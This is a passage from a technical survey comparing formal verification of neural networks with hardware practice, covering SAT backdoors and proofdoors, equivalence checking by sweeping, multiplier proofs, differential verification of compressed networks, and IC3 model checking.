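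However, the polynomial bound applies only to an idealised CDCL solver that always guesses the right variable and value, restarts after every conflict and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers choose by heuristics, and nobody has proved that those heuristics follow a proofdoor. The size of a proofdoor also depends on how the formula is divided into chunks. If a whole multiplication or addition in an arithmetic miter lies on one side of a cut, the interpolant can need at least 2ⁿ clauses for n-bit numbers, which is over four billion for 32 bits. The same formula may have a small proofdoor with different cuts. Determining whether a given division meets set limits on the parameters is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues prove their results for particular families of arithmetic circuits and do not measure proofdoors in competition formulas, so nobody yet knows how much of solvers' success on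 industrial formulas proofdoors explain.

### The width of a dense layer

The aircraft-advisory networks of the ACAS Xu benchmark have six dense hidden layers of 50 neurons, meaning that each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. Treewidth is defined on a graph, which here has a node for each neuron's output value and an edge between any two values that appear in the same equation. The equation for a neuron in the second hidden layer contains its own value and all 50 values from the first, so these 51 nodes are all joined to one another. Some bag must contain every node of a fully connected group, so the treewidth is at least 50. The incidence graph gives the same lower bound, because each of the 50 values occurs in each of the next layer's 50 equations.

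The pathwidth of the equations between hidden layers also has an upper limit of 99, however many layers the network has, because bags made of two neighbouring layers cover all these equations and contain 100 nodes each.

A width of 50 rules out the table method, but it is not by itself a reason for pessimism. A width between 50 and 99 in a network of 300 neurons is 17% to 33%, which is similar to or below the 32% average for application formulas, and CDCL settles many of those. The floating-point miter as a whole is also wide, yet the theorem shows that it has a short proof. Community structure doesn't settle the question either. A dense layer could have communities only if the sizes of the weights were taken into account, as researchers do when they measure modularity in trained networks. Even then, the result of Mull and colleagues means that a high modularity score would not guarantee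 an easy formula.

A more basic difference is that the table method works for SAT because a bag of Boolean variables has finitely many states, but a neuron's value is a real number, which can carry any amount of information. Low pathwidth therefore helps much less in a network. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons in each hidden layer. The equations of such a network have a pathwidth of at most about 7 at any depth, by the same argument as above, and SAT formulas with pathwidth that low can be solved in linear time.

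The construction encodes a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for a true variable and 3 for a false one, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Successive layers read off the digits and check the clauses. The hard part is excluding inputs that encode no assignment. Bournez and colleagues did this with a small subnetwork that, repeated enough times, outputs zero only for inputs close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and for two or three neurons and arbitrary inputs it is still open. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains another NP-completeness proof for four neurons, with any convex set of inputs.

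These are worst cases again, and they depend on exact arithmetic. The 32-bit numbers in a typical network have 24 significant bits, enough to encode about twelve variables as base-4 digits, and a formula that small is trivial to solve. The theorem does establish that, unless P = NP, no general algorithm can exploit narrow networks as algorithms can exploit narrow formulas. Slightly changing a hard network's weights at random would not make it easy to verify, according to the title of *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026).

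### Unstable neurons as a backdoor

Backdoors carry over better to neural networks. A network's u unstable neurons are effectively a strong backdoor. When a verifier fixes their states, it is left with 2ᵘ linear programs, which correspond to the 2ᵏ easy formulas. A single pass of bound propagation through the network lists these neurons, whereas finding a strong backdoor in a formula is very hard.

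That list need not be the smallest backdoor. Fixing one neuron tightens the bounds on others and may stabilise them. In the two-neuron network verified by hand in the previous section, the case where the first neuron was inactive needed no decision about the second. Clause learning may reduce the number of cases further, as it does for formulas. A question with a large u may therefore still be solvable, just as solvers settle application formulas whose measured backdoors contain 35% of the variables on average. But a small u guarantees that the question is tractable, and few explanations of SAT solvers' success offer a guarantee that is so easy to check on a network.

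The extension of backdoors by Mählmann and colleagues is less promising here. It exploits the fact that assigning a variable can split a formula into separate components, which a solver can then handle one at a time. The total work depends on how deeply the choices are nested, even if they involve many variables. Dense layers do not split this way, because if one of 50 neurons becomes inactive, the other 49 still feed every neuron in the next layer.

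Another possible backdoor is the input. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons divides its input space into at most about n^(h·d) regions on which it is linear. For ACAS Xu, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, that bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ activation patterns of 300 neurons, but still far too many to check individually.

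Ideally, the exponential part of a verification algorithm's running time would depend only on the number of inputs, not on the number of neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, even for networks with one hidden layer, because deciding whether a network ever produces a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. W[1]-hardness is evidence against such algorithms in roughly the way that NP-hardness is evidence against polynomial ones. Each additional hidden layer moves the problem to a higher level of the W hierarchy. If the depth may grow, the problem is NP-hard even with one input.

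Froese and colleagues also concluded that enumerating the regions is essentially the best possible method. That conclusion relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve SAT with three literals per clause grows exponentially in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, when each published an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a computer-checked proof. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis and still stands. The new algorithms also don't help with verification in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is the same as exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

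### Summaries between layers

For dense layers, the proofdoor idea suggests that the interpolants between chunks are more useful to study than the width. If each neuron's equation is its own chunk, the chunk's incidence graph is a star, with the equation in the middle and the values around it, so its pathwidth is only 1. The difficulty is then in the interpolants, which have to summarise what the earlier layers can produce in terms of up to about a hundred shared values.

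Bound propagation already works with summaries of this kind. After each layer it keeps two inequalities per neuron, or 100 for a layer of 50. The theorem of Singh and colleagues does not apply directly, because a new bound depends on about 50 earlier ones, and with s = 50 the factor 3ˢ would be about 7·10²³. But that factor comes from reasoning by resolution, and a verifier can add up 50 inequalities in one fast arithmetic step. The summary is therefore easy to derive, but it may not meet the other requirement, that it be strong enough to contradict the rest.

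For example, let p and q be the outputs of the neurons in the two-neuron network, so that the network's output is p + q. The property to prove is that p + q never exceeds 2.5. Interval bounds show that p and q are both between 0 and 2. This follows from the first layer but allows p + q = 4, so it isn't an interpolant. The inequality p + q ≤ 2 is an interpolant, and it is shorter than the interval bounds. Finding it required splitting into cases.

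The right summaries were easy to guess for the floating-point adder because the two circuits were copies of each other, and every wire in one had a counterpart in the other. A single trained network has no second copy to compare it with, and training doesn't ensure that a few inequalities can describe what one layer passes to the next. If a good summary has to list separate cases, the number of cases can grow as fast as 2ᵘ. Short summaries may still exist for many questions, especially on small input regions, where each layer is close to linear.

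## Circuit equivalence checking: restrained designs and hard multipliers

A chip designer, unlike someone who trains a network, nearly always has a second version of the design to compare against. Engineers describe a design as registers and the operations between them. A logic synthesis tool turns this description into gates, then restructures the gates to save area, power or time. Any of these steps could introduce an error, so a separate program called an equivalence checker proves that the gates still match the description. In *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, an account of practice at IBM, Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues (2006) call the simplest version of this check by far the most widespread form of formal verification in the industry. Much of the hardware precedent therefore consists of proofs that two versions of a circuit agree,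 which do not show that either version is correct.

### How a checker compares two circuits

The checker first joins the two versions in a miter, a circuit that signals any difference between their outputs. Solving the whole miter with a SAT solver often takes too long on large circuits, so checkers first look for internal signals that match, a procedure called SAT sweeping. Andreas Kuehlmann and Florian Krohm introduced an early form in 1997 that used decision diagrams instead of a SAT solver. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) describes the SAT version.

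An adder makes a good example. It passes a carry from each bit position to the next, and an original design might compute the carry out of position i as

cᵢ = (aᵢ ∧ bᵢ) ∨ (cᵢ₋₁ ∧ (aᵢ ∨ bᵢ)).

The adder also needs aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, to produce its sum. A synthesis tool can save a gate by using that signal again in the carry:

dᵢ = (aᵢ ∧ bᵢ) ∨ (dᵢ₋₁ ∧ (aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ)).

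Both versions receive the same starting carry c0. The checker first merges identical gates, such as the two copies of a1 ∧ b1, which takes only a table lookup. Then it simulates both circuits on a few random inputs and groups the signals whose values match every time. In the table, the first three columns of values are random inputs, and the last two come from the solver.

| Signal (values of a1, b1, c0 on the right) | 1,0,1 | 0,0,1 | 0,1,0 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,1 |
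|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 ∨ b1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a1 ⊕ b1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c0 ∧ (a1 ∨ b1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c0 ∧ (a1 ⊕ b1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After three inputs, the first two signals look equal, and so do the other four. The checker tests these guesses with a SAT solver, working from the inputs towards the outputs. The solver finds a counterexample for the first pair, a1 = b1 = 1 with c0 = 0. Simulating this input also separates c1 and d1 from the two signals above them. A second counterexample separates those upper two from each other. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" for c1 and d1, so they are equal on every input, and the checker merges them into one signal.

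The merge makes the next position easy to check, because c2 and d2 now both depend on a2, b2 and c1. The solver can prove c2 and d2 equal without analyzing how either circuit computed c1. A 32-bit adder has 65 inputs, or about 4·10¹⁹ input combinations, but this proof takes only 32 small steps with eight combinations each.

Much of the engineering goes into making better guesses. Mishchenko and colleagues simulated the circuit on each counterexample and on the variants made by flipping one of its input bits. This roughly halved the number of failed guesses in cases where they dominated the running time. They could only speculate why it works on real circuits, and they expected it to fail on random functions. They also warned that equivalence checking is not a solved problem, because existing methods keep failing on larger circuits and in new uses.

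The basic procedure is still in use. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes the same cycle of simulating, proving and merging, and *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes specialised miter solvers that group signals by their simulated values before attempting a proof.

### Where the matching points come from

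Sweeping is fast only if the two circuits agree at many internal points. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) attributes the power of sweeping to the many equivalent internal signals that the two circuits often contain. Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues (2002), in *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification*, observe that a miter contains many identical substructures that both designs use. They add that 30% to 50% of the gates in newly generated industrial circuits are redundant because of how tools translate the engineers' descriptions.

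These matches exist because one circuit came from the other through a series of local changes that each left most signals alone, not because anyone added them to help the checker. In the adder, the tool changed the logic inside each bit position but kept the carry between positions. Such local changes are a weaker requirement than engineers designing the circuit so that a proof would succeed. The requirement could be met even by objects that nobody designed, provided that one came from the other.

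### Optimisations that designers avoid

The adder has no memory, but real chips have registers, each of which stores a bit from one clock tick to the next. The usual checker pairs every register in one version with a register in the other. It then treats the stored bits as extra inputs and the bits about to enter the registers as extra outputs. This leaves two circuits without memory, which the checker can compare by sweeping.

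This breaks down when an optimisation changes the registers themselves. Suppose a circuit computes a ∧ b and stores the result. Retiming, which moves registers across gates, can turn it into a circuit that stores a and b separately and computes the AND after the clock tick. The two circuits give the same outputs at every tick if their registers start with suitable values, but the register that held a ∧ b has no counterpart in the new circuit. The checker must now take into account which combinations of stored bits can arise. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

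If hardware verification succeeds because designers accommodate it, they should be avoiding such changes, and there is evidence that they do. Baumgartner and colleagues report that changes to registers often forced a team to repeat its functional verification, so "certain design suboptimalities are instead tolerated". Mishchenko and Brayton (2008) write in *Recording Synthesis History for Sequential Verification* that strong optimisations of this kind "are not applied because they are hard to verify". In *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues (2024) found that commercial tools still mostly optimised the logic between registers and left the registers unchanged, apart from a few special cases, because customers regard a proof of equivalence as virtually compulsory.

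Tool builders also consider the checker when they choose their methods. In *Scalable Sequential Logic Synthesis Using Observability Don’t Care Conditions*, Marakkalage, Testa and colleagues (2025) present an optimisation that exploits combinations of stored bits that never occur. Their method doesn't use retiming, which moves registers across gates. They count this as an advantage for industrial use, because retiming can remove the "anchor points" that a checker needs.

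These researchers build synthesis and verification tools, so they have some incentive to describe a gap that their own work fills. None of them counted how often design teams gave up an optimisation. Still, their accounts are consistent over almost twenty years, and IBM was describing its own chips.

Testa and colleagues give an idea of how much designers lose through this restraint. They let the synthesis tool merge registers and simplify logic across clock ticks, and had it record which regions it changed, which registers it merged and what their starting values were. The checker uses these records as hints but confirms each one before relying on it, so a wrong hint can't lead to a false proof. The standard checker could not verify the new optimisations on ten commercial designs, while the checker with hints proved all ten designs correct. The optimisations saved an average of 2.0% of the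 area and 1.9% of the power, and at most 3.6% and 5.4% respectively. So designers who wanted a proof had been giving up about 2% of area and power by avoiding these particular optimisations. Retiming and more radical changes might save more.

### When the designers don't hold back

IBM engineers sometimes changed registers by hand to meet the timing or power demands of high-end processors, so the company built a stronger checker, SixthSense, to handle these changes. SixthSense picks out pairs of signals anywhere in the two designs that may be equal, and provisionally treats them all as equal. It then tries to prove each pair equal, drops the pairs that fail and starts again with the rest. Baumgartner and colleagues give three examples.

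| Redesigned unit | Registers before | Registers after | Time to prove equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| vector and floating-point unit | 82,151 | 82,165 | 5,109 s |
| instruction unit | 132,081 | 109,493 | 2,378 s |
| 64-bit multiplier | 1,623 | 2,145 | 22,068 s |

In the vector unit, 17,062 registers had no counterpart in the other version, but the proof still completed in under an hour and a half. IBM had used the tool for many thousands of checks by 2006. "Unsolved" results were uncommon even on large designs, and an expert could almost always resolve them by adjusting the sequence of algorithms.

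That weakens the claim that hardware verification works because designers hold back. The simpler checkers required strict pairing of registers, but a better checker could work without it. Goldberg (2015) adds that more efficient equivalence checking allows more powerful synthesis, and so better designs. The changes that designers avoid therefore depend on the checkers available at the time.

SixthSense needed the two designs to have a common origin, however. Baumgartner and colleagues say that it can handle tens of thousands of registers partly because the designs have a significant number of internal equivalences. With clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of a chip to save power, the designer's informal reasoning can become the proof, as advocates of design for proof would expect. In *Combinational Techniques for Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Savoj, Berthelot and colleagues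 (2010) note that engineers justify many such changes informally by thinking through a fixed number of clock ticks. They proved theorems about when a comparison of this sort reduces to one without memory, which takes much less computation.

### Why multipliers resisted

The multiplier is by far the smallest design in IBM's table and took the longest to verify. The instruction unit had about 33 times as many gates in the checker's internal representation, yet its proof took about a ninth of the time.

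This is hard to reconcile with the view that hardware verification succeeds because circuits are modular and designed by people. Few circuits are more orderly than a multiplier, and its designers know why it works. To multiply two n-bit numbers x and y, it forms all the products xᵢ ∧ yⱼ of single bits, sorts them into columns by i + j, and adds up the columns with a grid of nearly identical adder cells, as in long multiplication on paper.

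Decision diagrams were the first general method to fail on multipliers. A binary decision diagram represents a function as a flowchart that tests the inputs in a fixed order and merges identical parts. For a given input order, two circuits compute the same function exactly when their diagrams are identical, so comparing them is trivial once they are built. Randal Bryant, who had popularized the method, proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the inputs. Philipp Woelfel later raised the lower bound to about 2^(n/2)/61 nodes. For 128-bit numbers that is more than 3·10¹⁷ nodes, so faster computers will not make this approach practical.

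Sweeping fails for a different reason. In the miter that compares x·y with y·x, the single-bit products match, because xᵢ ∧ yⱼ equals yⱼ ∧ xᵢ, and so do the final results. Almost nothing in between can be merged, because one circuit adds shifted copies of x and the other adds shifted copies of y. With three-bit numbers x = 3 and y = 5, the running totals are 3, 3 and 15 in one circuit and 5, 15 and 15 in the other. With so few matching points, the checker has to fall back on plain SAT solving, and CDCL solvers have struggled with multiplier miters well below the 32 or 64 bits of ordinary processors.

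Many researchers took this to mean that no short resolution proof exists, as with the pigeonhole formula. Singh and colleagues recall that Paul Beame and Vincent Liew disproved this conjecture by finding short proofs for several common types of multiplier. The idea behind these proofs is simple and can be explained using 64-bit numbers.

1. Suppose that the two circuits' results agree on the lower bits and first differ at bit k.
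2. Consider only column k and the six columns to its right. Both circuits add up the same single-bit products there, so their totals for this strip can differ only through the carries that enter from further right.
3. At most 63 carries can enter the strip in either circuit, so the totals differ by at most 63, counted in units of the strip's rightmost column.
4. But if the results agree on the six lower bits of the strip and differ at bit k, the totals must differ by 64 or by an odd multiple of 64. This is a contradiction.

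For n-bit numbers the strip needs only about log n columns, and resolution can handle a strip that narrow in a polynomial number of steps. Each bit of the result has one strip, so the whole proof is also polynomial in length.

The solvers had therefore failed to find short proofs that existed. To find one, a solver would have had to concentrate on the right strip, and its general-purpose heuristics do not lead it to do so. This is somewhat encouraging for neural network verification, because decades of failure by good solvers were not evidence that the proofs had to be long.

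### Multipliers as algebra

In practice, the largest advance came from leaving clauses behind. Daniela Kaufmann, Armin Biere and Manuel Kauers treat each gate as a polynomial equation over variables that are 0 or 1. An AND gate gives c = ab, and an exclusive-or gives s = a + b − 2ab. A half adder, which adds two bits, consists of exactly these two gates, and its outputs satisfy

s + 2c = a + b − 2ab + 2ab = a + b.

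The awkward product term has vanished. A two-bit multiplier shows how this leads to a proof. Its lowest output is s0 = x0y0. One half adder takes x1y0 and x0y1 and produces s1 and a carry c. Another takes x1y1 and c and produces s2 and s3. The number that the outputs represent is

s0 + 2s1 + 4s2 + 8s3
= s0 + 2s1 + 4(x1y1 + c)
= x0y0 + 2(x1y0 + x0y1) + 4x1y1
= (x0 + 2x1)(y0 + 2y1).

Each of the first two steps replaces the outputs of one half adder with its inputs, and the last line is the product the circuit should compute. The proof does not split into cases, and it extends to larger multipliers with more steps of the same kind.

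In the algebraic method, the intermediate polynomials can become enormous when the last stage of a multiplier uses a fast adder with complicated carry logic. In 2019 Kaufmann, Biere and Kauers solved this problem with a program that replaces the fast adder with a simple one, uses a SAT solver to prove that the two adders are equivalent, and does the rest by algebra. It automatically verified 64-bit multipliers of many different designs.

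It succeeds because multiplication has an exact one-line specification and because the program can recognise the adder cells in the circuit. Synthesis tools often restructure gates across the boundaries of those cells. The cancellation then fails, and the polynomials can again grow too large to handle. In 2025 Kaufmann and her collaborators were still developing ways to recover simple linear relations between signals from circuits that a synthesis tool had optimised. In the same year, *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* applied a mixture of sweeping methods to arithmetic circuits. Multipliers are no longer a general barrier, but heavily optimised ones are still a research problem.

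This history partly supports both sides of the argument about networks. Verifying multipliers looked hopeless for decades and then became routine in many cases, as optimists would predict. But this happened because people worked out why a multiplier is correct, in terms of numbers rather than bits, and built that knowledge into a special-purpose tool, not because general SAT solving improved. Nobody yet has a comparable explanation for a trained network, and there is usually no exact specification to check it against, such as x·y for a multiplier.

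### Comparing a network with its compressed copy

Checking a compressed neural network against the original is a close counterpart to circuit equivalence checking. Engineers often compress networks to run them on cheap or fast hardware. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer digits, and pruning removes weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. The compressed network is derived from the original, much as an optimised circuit is derived from its description, so each of its neurons has an obvious match in the original.

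Verifiers for single networks can't use this. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tested whether two such tools could prove that a network computes the same thing as itself. They joined two identical copies into one network that outputs the difference between them, the equivalent of a miter. DeepPoly could not prove that the difference was close to zero, and ReluVal ran for several hours without finishing. *ReluDiff*'s method took less than a second.

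For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2.1x) in the original network and ReLU(2x) in the rounded copy, with x between −1 and 1. The first output lies between 0 and 2.1 and the second between 0 and 2. A verifier that bounds them separately can conclude only that their difference lies between −2 and 2.1, because it does not use the fact that both neurons receive the same x. Differential verification bounds the difference directly. Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size. Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1. This requires no case split, even though both neurons are unstable.

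In later layers the inputs differ as well as the weights. If a connection has weight w and input x in the original, and w′ and x′ in the copy, then

w·x − w′·x′ = w·(x − x′) + (w − w′)·x′.

The first term is the difference from the previous layer, multiplied by the weight. The second term is the new difference that compression adds. When both are small, the verifier can propagate a tight bound layer by layer.

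The analogy with sweeping is close but imperfect, because a neuron in a compressed network almost never exactly equals its counterpart in the uncompressed one. When a circuit checker proves two signals equal, it merges them, which leaves no difference to track. A network verifier has to track the difference through later layers, and a dense layer may amplify it. Checking a network therefore gets harder with every layer, whereas each step in checking a long circuit can be as easy as in a short one.

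Paulsen and colleagues tested 842 properties of small networks for aircraft advisories, handwritten digits and human activity recognition. They proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413, and their tool was often ten to a hundred times faster. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) refined the approximations. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) extended this work with a tool called VeryDiff and compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks. The task was to prove that a pruned network's outputs stay close to the original's or, for the particle physics networks, that the pruned network chooses the same label whenever the original is confident.

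| Networks | VeryDiff: proofs | α,β-CROWN: proofs | Median speed-up of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
| particle physics (Large Hadron Collider) | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

The speed-ups cover only questions that both tools settled. Teuber and colleagues caution that the speed-up for the digit networks may be exaggerated, since α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there refining bounds. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples for those networks, 110 against VeryDiff's 62. But VeryDiff has a large lead in proofs, which comes from pairing neurons. Turning on that part of the tool raised the number of proofs for the digit networks about fifteenfold.

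In the worst case, checking that the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is still as hard as proving a property of one network, because both problems are coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking whether two networks always choose the same label is also coNP-complete. As with circuits, the questions engineers ask in practice are easier because one network was derived from the other.

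Whether differential verification helps depends on the property, though. It doesn't help when the task is to show that both networks always choose the same label, and it even slowed VeryDiff down. Near the border between two labels, the original's top two scores are almost equal, so even a tiny difference between the networks can reverse their order. A bound on the difference is useful only where the original has some margin, so Teuber and colleagues require the same label only on inputs where the original's confidence is above some level. At 90% confidence, the top score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the copy can choose another label only if compression shifts the gap by at least that much. For this weaker property, differential verification again helps over large parts of the input space, whereas local robustness would cover only small boxes around chosen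 examples.

How an engineer compresses the network also affects the proof. *SimCert* (2026) notes that most quantisation methods leave the architecture unchanged, so existing differential tools apply to them, whereas people who prune networks mostly rely on tests and have no formal guarantee. *MUC-G4* (2025) records combinations of neuron states that the verifier ruled out for the original network and tries them again on the compressed one. They carried over well to quantised networks but less well to pruned ones, where the search required more computation. Overall speed was still disappointing, which the paper attributes largely to its use of a standard linear-programming solver. VeryDiff's results show that pruning need not prevent a proof, but the paper also predicts that the advantage will shrink as the weights of the two networks move further apart.

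Quantisation that keeps every neuron in place thus resembles synthesis that leaves the registers unchanged. Engineers keep this structure for convenience, but it also makes equivalence easier to prove. Two networks trained from different random weights are more like the multipliers for x·y and y·x. They may give nearly the same answers, but a neuron in one has no particular relation to the neuron in the same position in the other, so pairing them doesn't help a verifier.

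A few properties of a single network also let a verifier compare two copies. To prove that no small change to any input alters a confident answer, the verifier can compare the network with itself on two slightly different inputs. The copies have identical weights, although their inputs differ. Most specifications don't provide a second copy. For example, a rule that an aircraft controller must advise a turn in certain situations involves one network and one input, so the verifier has no corresponding neurons to compare with the network's internal ones.

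A copy proved equivalent to the original also has the original's mistakes. This matters less in hardware, because engineers wrote the original description and have checked it with simulation and other proofs. For a compressed network, the original comes from training, and someone has to verify it without a reference to compare it against to find out whether it is safe.

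## Hardware model checking: invariants and module boundaries

To check an original design rather than a copy, engineers state a property it should have, such as "the arbiter never grants the bus to two devices at once". They then run a model checker, a program that either proves the property or finds a run of the circuit that violates it. A chip may run for years, so the proof has to cover runs of any length. The same is true for a network that steers an aircraft, but not for an image classifier, which processes each image once and keeps no memory of it.

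### Bounded checks and invariants

Suppose a designer wants a three-bit counter to count from 0 to 5 and then return to 0. Its registers c2, c1 and c0 hold the binary digits of the current value, so 6 means c2 = 1, c1 = 1 and c0 = 0. The gates would take 6 to 7 and 7 to 0, although the designer never intended the counter to hold either 6 or 7. The task is to prove that the counter, starting from 0, never reaches 7.

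Bounded model checking joins k copies of the circuit's logic end to end, one for each clock tick, and uses a SAT solver to look for a run of at most k ticks that reaches a bad state. With k = 5, this proves that the counter avoids 7 for five ticks but proves nothing about the sixth. Eight ticks would cover all eight states here, but a circuit with 100 registers can have 2¹⁰⁰ states. Finding a fault that appears only when a 32-bit counter overflows would take more than four billion copies.

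A proof that covers runs of any length relies on an inductive invariant. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step of the system leaves. If the set also excludes the bad states, no run can reach one. Checking a proposed invariant is comparatively easy, because each condition involves at most one step.

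The difficulty is finding the invariant. "The counter is not at 7" is true in every run but is not inductive, because 6 satisfies it and leads to 7. "The counter is at most 5" is inductive.

### IC3 on the counter

In 2011 Aaron Bradley published IC3, an algorithm that searches for inductive invariants automatically and that many tools call property-directed reachability. It maintains a series of sets of states, F0, F1, F2 and so on. F0 contains the initial states, and each later set Fk contains at least every state that the circuit can reach within k ticks. IC3 describes each set by clauses over the registers, so adding a clause makes the set smaller. For the counter, F0 contains only 0, and F1 starts out as every state except 7.

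1. The SAT solver looks for a state in F1 that leads to 7 and finds 6.
2. It then checks whether any state in F0 leads to 6. The only state in F0 is 0, which leads to 1, so IC3 can remove 6 from F1 with the clause (¬c2 ∨ ¬c1 ∨ c0).
3. Removing states one at a time would take far too long on a real circuit, so IC3 tries to shorten the clause, since a shorter clause removes more states. The initial state must still satisfy it, and so must every state one step from F0. Both c0 and ¬c1 can go. The remaining clause, ¬c2, removes 4, 5, 6 and 7 together.
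4. No state in F1 now leads to 7, so IC3 opens F2, again with everything except 7. It tries to carry the clause ¬c2 over from F1, but this fails because 3 leads to 4.
5. The solver finds 6 again, this time in F2. No state in F1 leads to 6, so IC3 removes it and shortens the clause as before. It has to stop at (¬c2 ∨ ¬c1), because 3 leads to 4, which violates ¬c2, and 1 leads to 2, which violates ¬c1.
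6. No state in F2 leads to 7, so IC3 opens F3 and tries to carry over (¬c2 ∨ ¬c1). This works, because every value from 0 to 5 leads to another value from 0 to 5.

| Set | Clause learned | Counter values in the set |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | (initial state) | 0 |
| F1 | ¬c2 | 0 to 3 |
| F2 | (¬c2 ∨ ¬c1) | 0 to 5 |
| F3 | (¬c2 ∨ ¬c1) | 0 to 5 |

F2 and F3 are equal, so no step leaves F2, and IC3 has found an inductive invariant. If some state in an earlier set had led to 6, IC3 would have tried to remove that state first, working backwards. A chain that reaches back to the initial state is a real run to a bad state, which means the design has a bug.

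No query involves more than one step, however long the circuit runs. IC3 learns clauses from failed attempts, as CDCL does, and it needs an invariant that a manageable number of clauses can express. For the counter, one clause with two literals was enough. It expresses, in terms of the registers, the designer's intention that the counter stay below 6.

### Contracts between blocks

Model checkers rarely handle a whole processor at once, so engineers prove properties of its blocks separately. For example, a buffer that receives data from a sender never loses any if the sender never writes while the buffer's "full" signal is on. One proof shows that the buffer loses no data under this assumption, and another shows that the sender meets it. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the general rule, called assume-guarantee reasoning. If one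 component has property P whenever assumption A holds, and the other guarantees A, then the two together have P. If each block has 50 one-bit registers, it has at most 2⁵⁰ states, while the combined circuit can have 2¹⁰⁰.

The sender's proof may in turn need to assume that the buffer turns on its "full" signal in time. The two proofs can soundly rely on each other if each block's guarantee at one tick depends only on what the other block did at earlier ticks, because then neither block can be the first to break the contract.

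*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* calls finding suitable assumptions the main challenge of the method. Hardware engineers already have some of these assumptions, because different teams build the sender and the buffer and need a written protocol to make them fit together. The protocol often needs additions for a proof, and finding them is still a research topic. Simic and Baddam (2025), in *Achieving Full Liveness Proofs via a Systematic Assume-Guarantee Approach*, generate helper properties iteratively, and Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, infer invariants one component at a time.

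The best-known industrial example is Intel's Core i7. Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that Intel had made formal verification the primary means of validating the processor's execution cluster, which carries out all its microinstructions, and had dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster entirely. They mainly used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of fixed bits to cover all values at once. The project took about twenty person-years for one component of a processor core, and they concluded that full formal verification of a component is competitive "under the right circumstances". This is strong evidence that proof can replace testing on a real product, but also that much of the success came from skilled labour, not just solvers.

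### What model checkers fail to finish

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) reports that verifying even a small circuit module with today's tools can take days or never finish. Engineers therefore often settle for bounded model checking, which gives no guarantee for runs longer than the bound. The median chip project spends 60% of its time on verification of all kinds, including simulation.

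*Neural Model Checking* proposes a rival method, so its criticism of existing tools may be biased, but competition results also support that criticism. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, gave each tool one hour per problem on a 16-core machine with 120 GB of memory.

| Type of problem | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
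| safety, described bit by bit | 330 | 274 (83%) |
| safety, with memory arrays | 310 | 165 (53%) |
| liveness | 264 | 220 (83%) |

A safety property rules out bad states, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. The winner in the first row, rIC3, is built around IC3. Its 274 results were 175 proofs and 99 counterexamples. Every tool failed on 86 of the 594 bit-level problems in the first and last rows.

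These percentages don't estimate the share of industrial modules that a model checker can handle. The organisers first removed 5,412 of 20,532 problems because every tool solved them within ten seconds, and university groups had submitted nearly all of that year's new problems. The results are a better measure of progress. The organisers also ran a 2020 version of Superprove, which had won earlier competitions. It solved 255 of the 330 problems in the first row, and five years of work by many teams raised that number by only 19.

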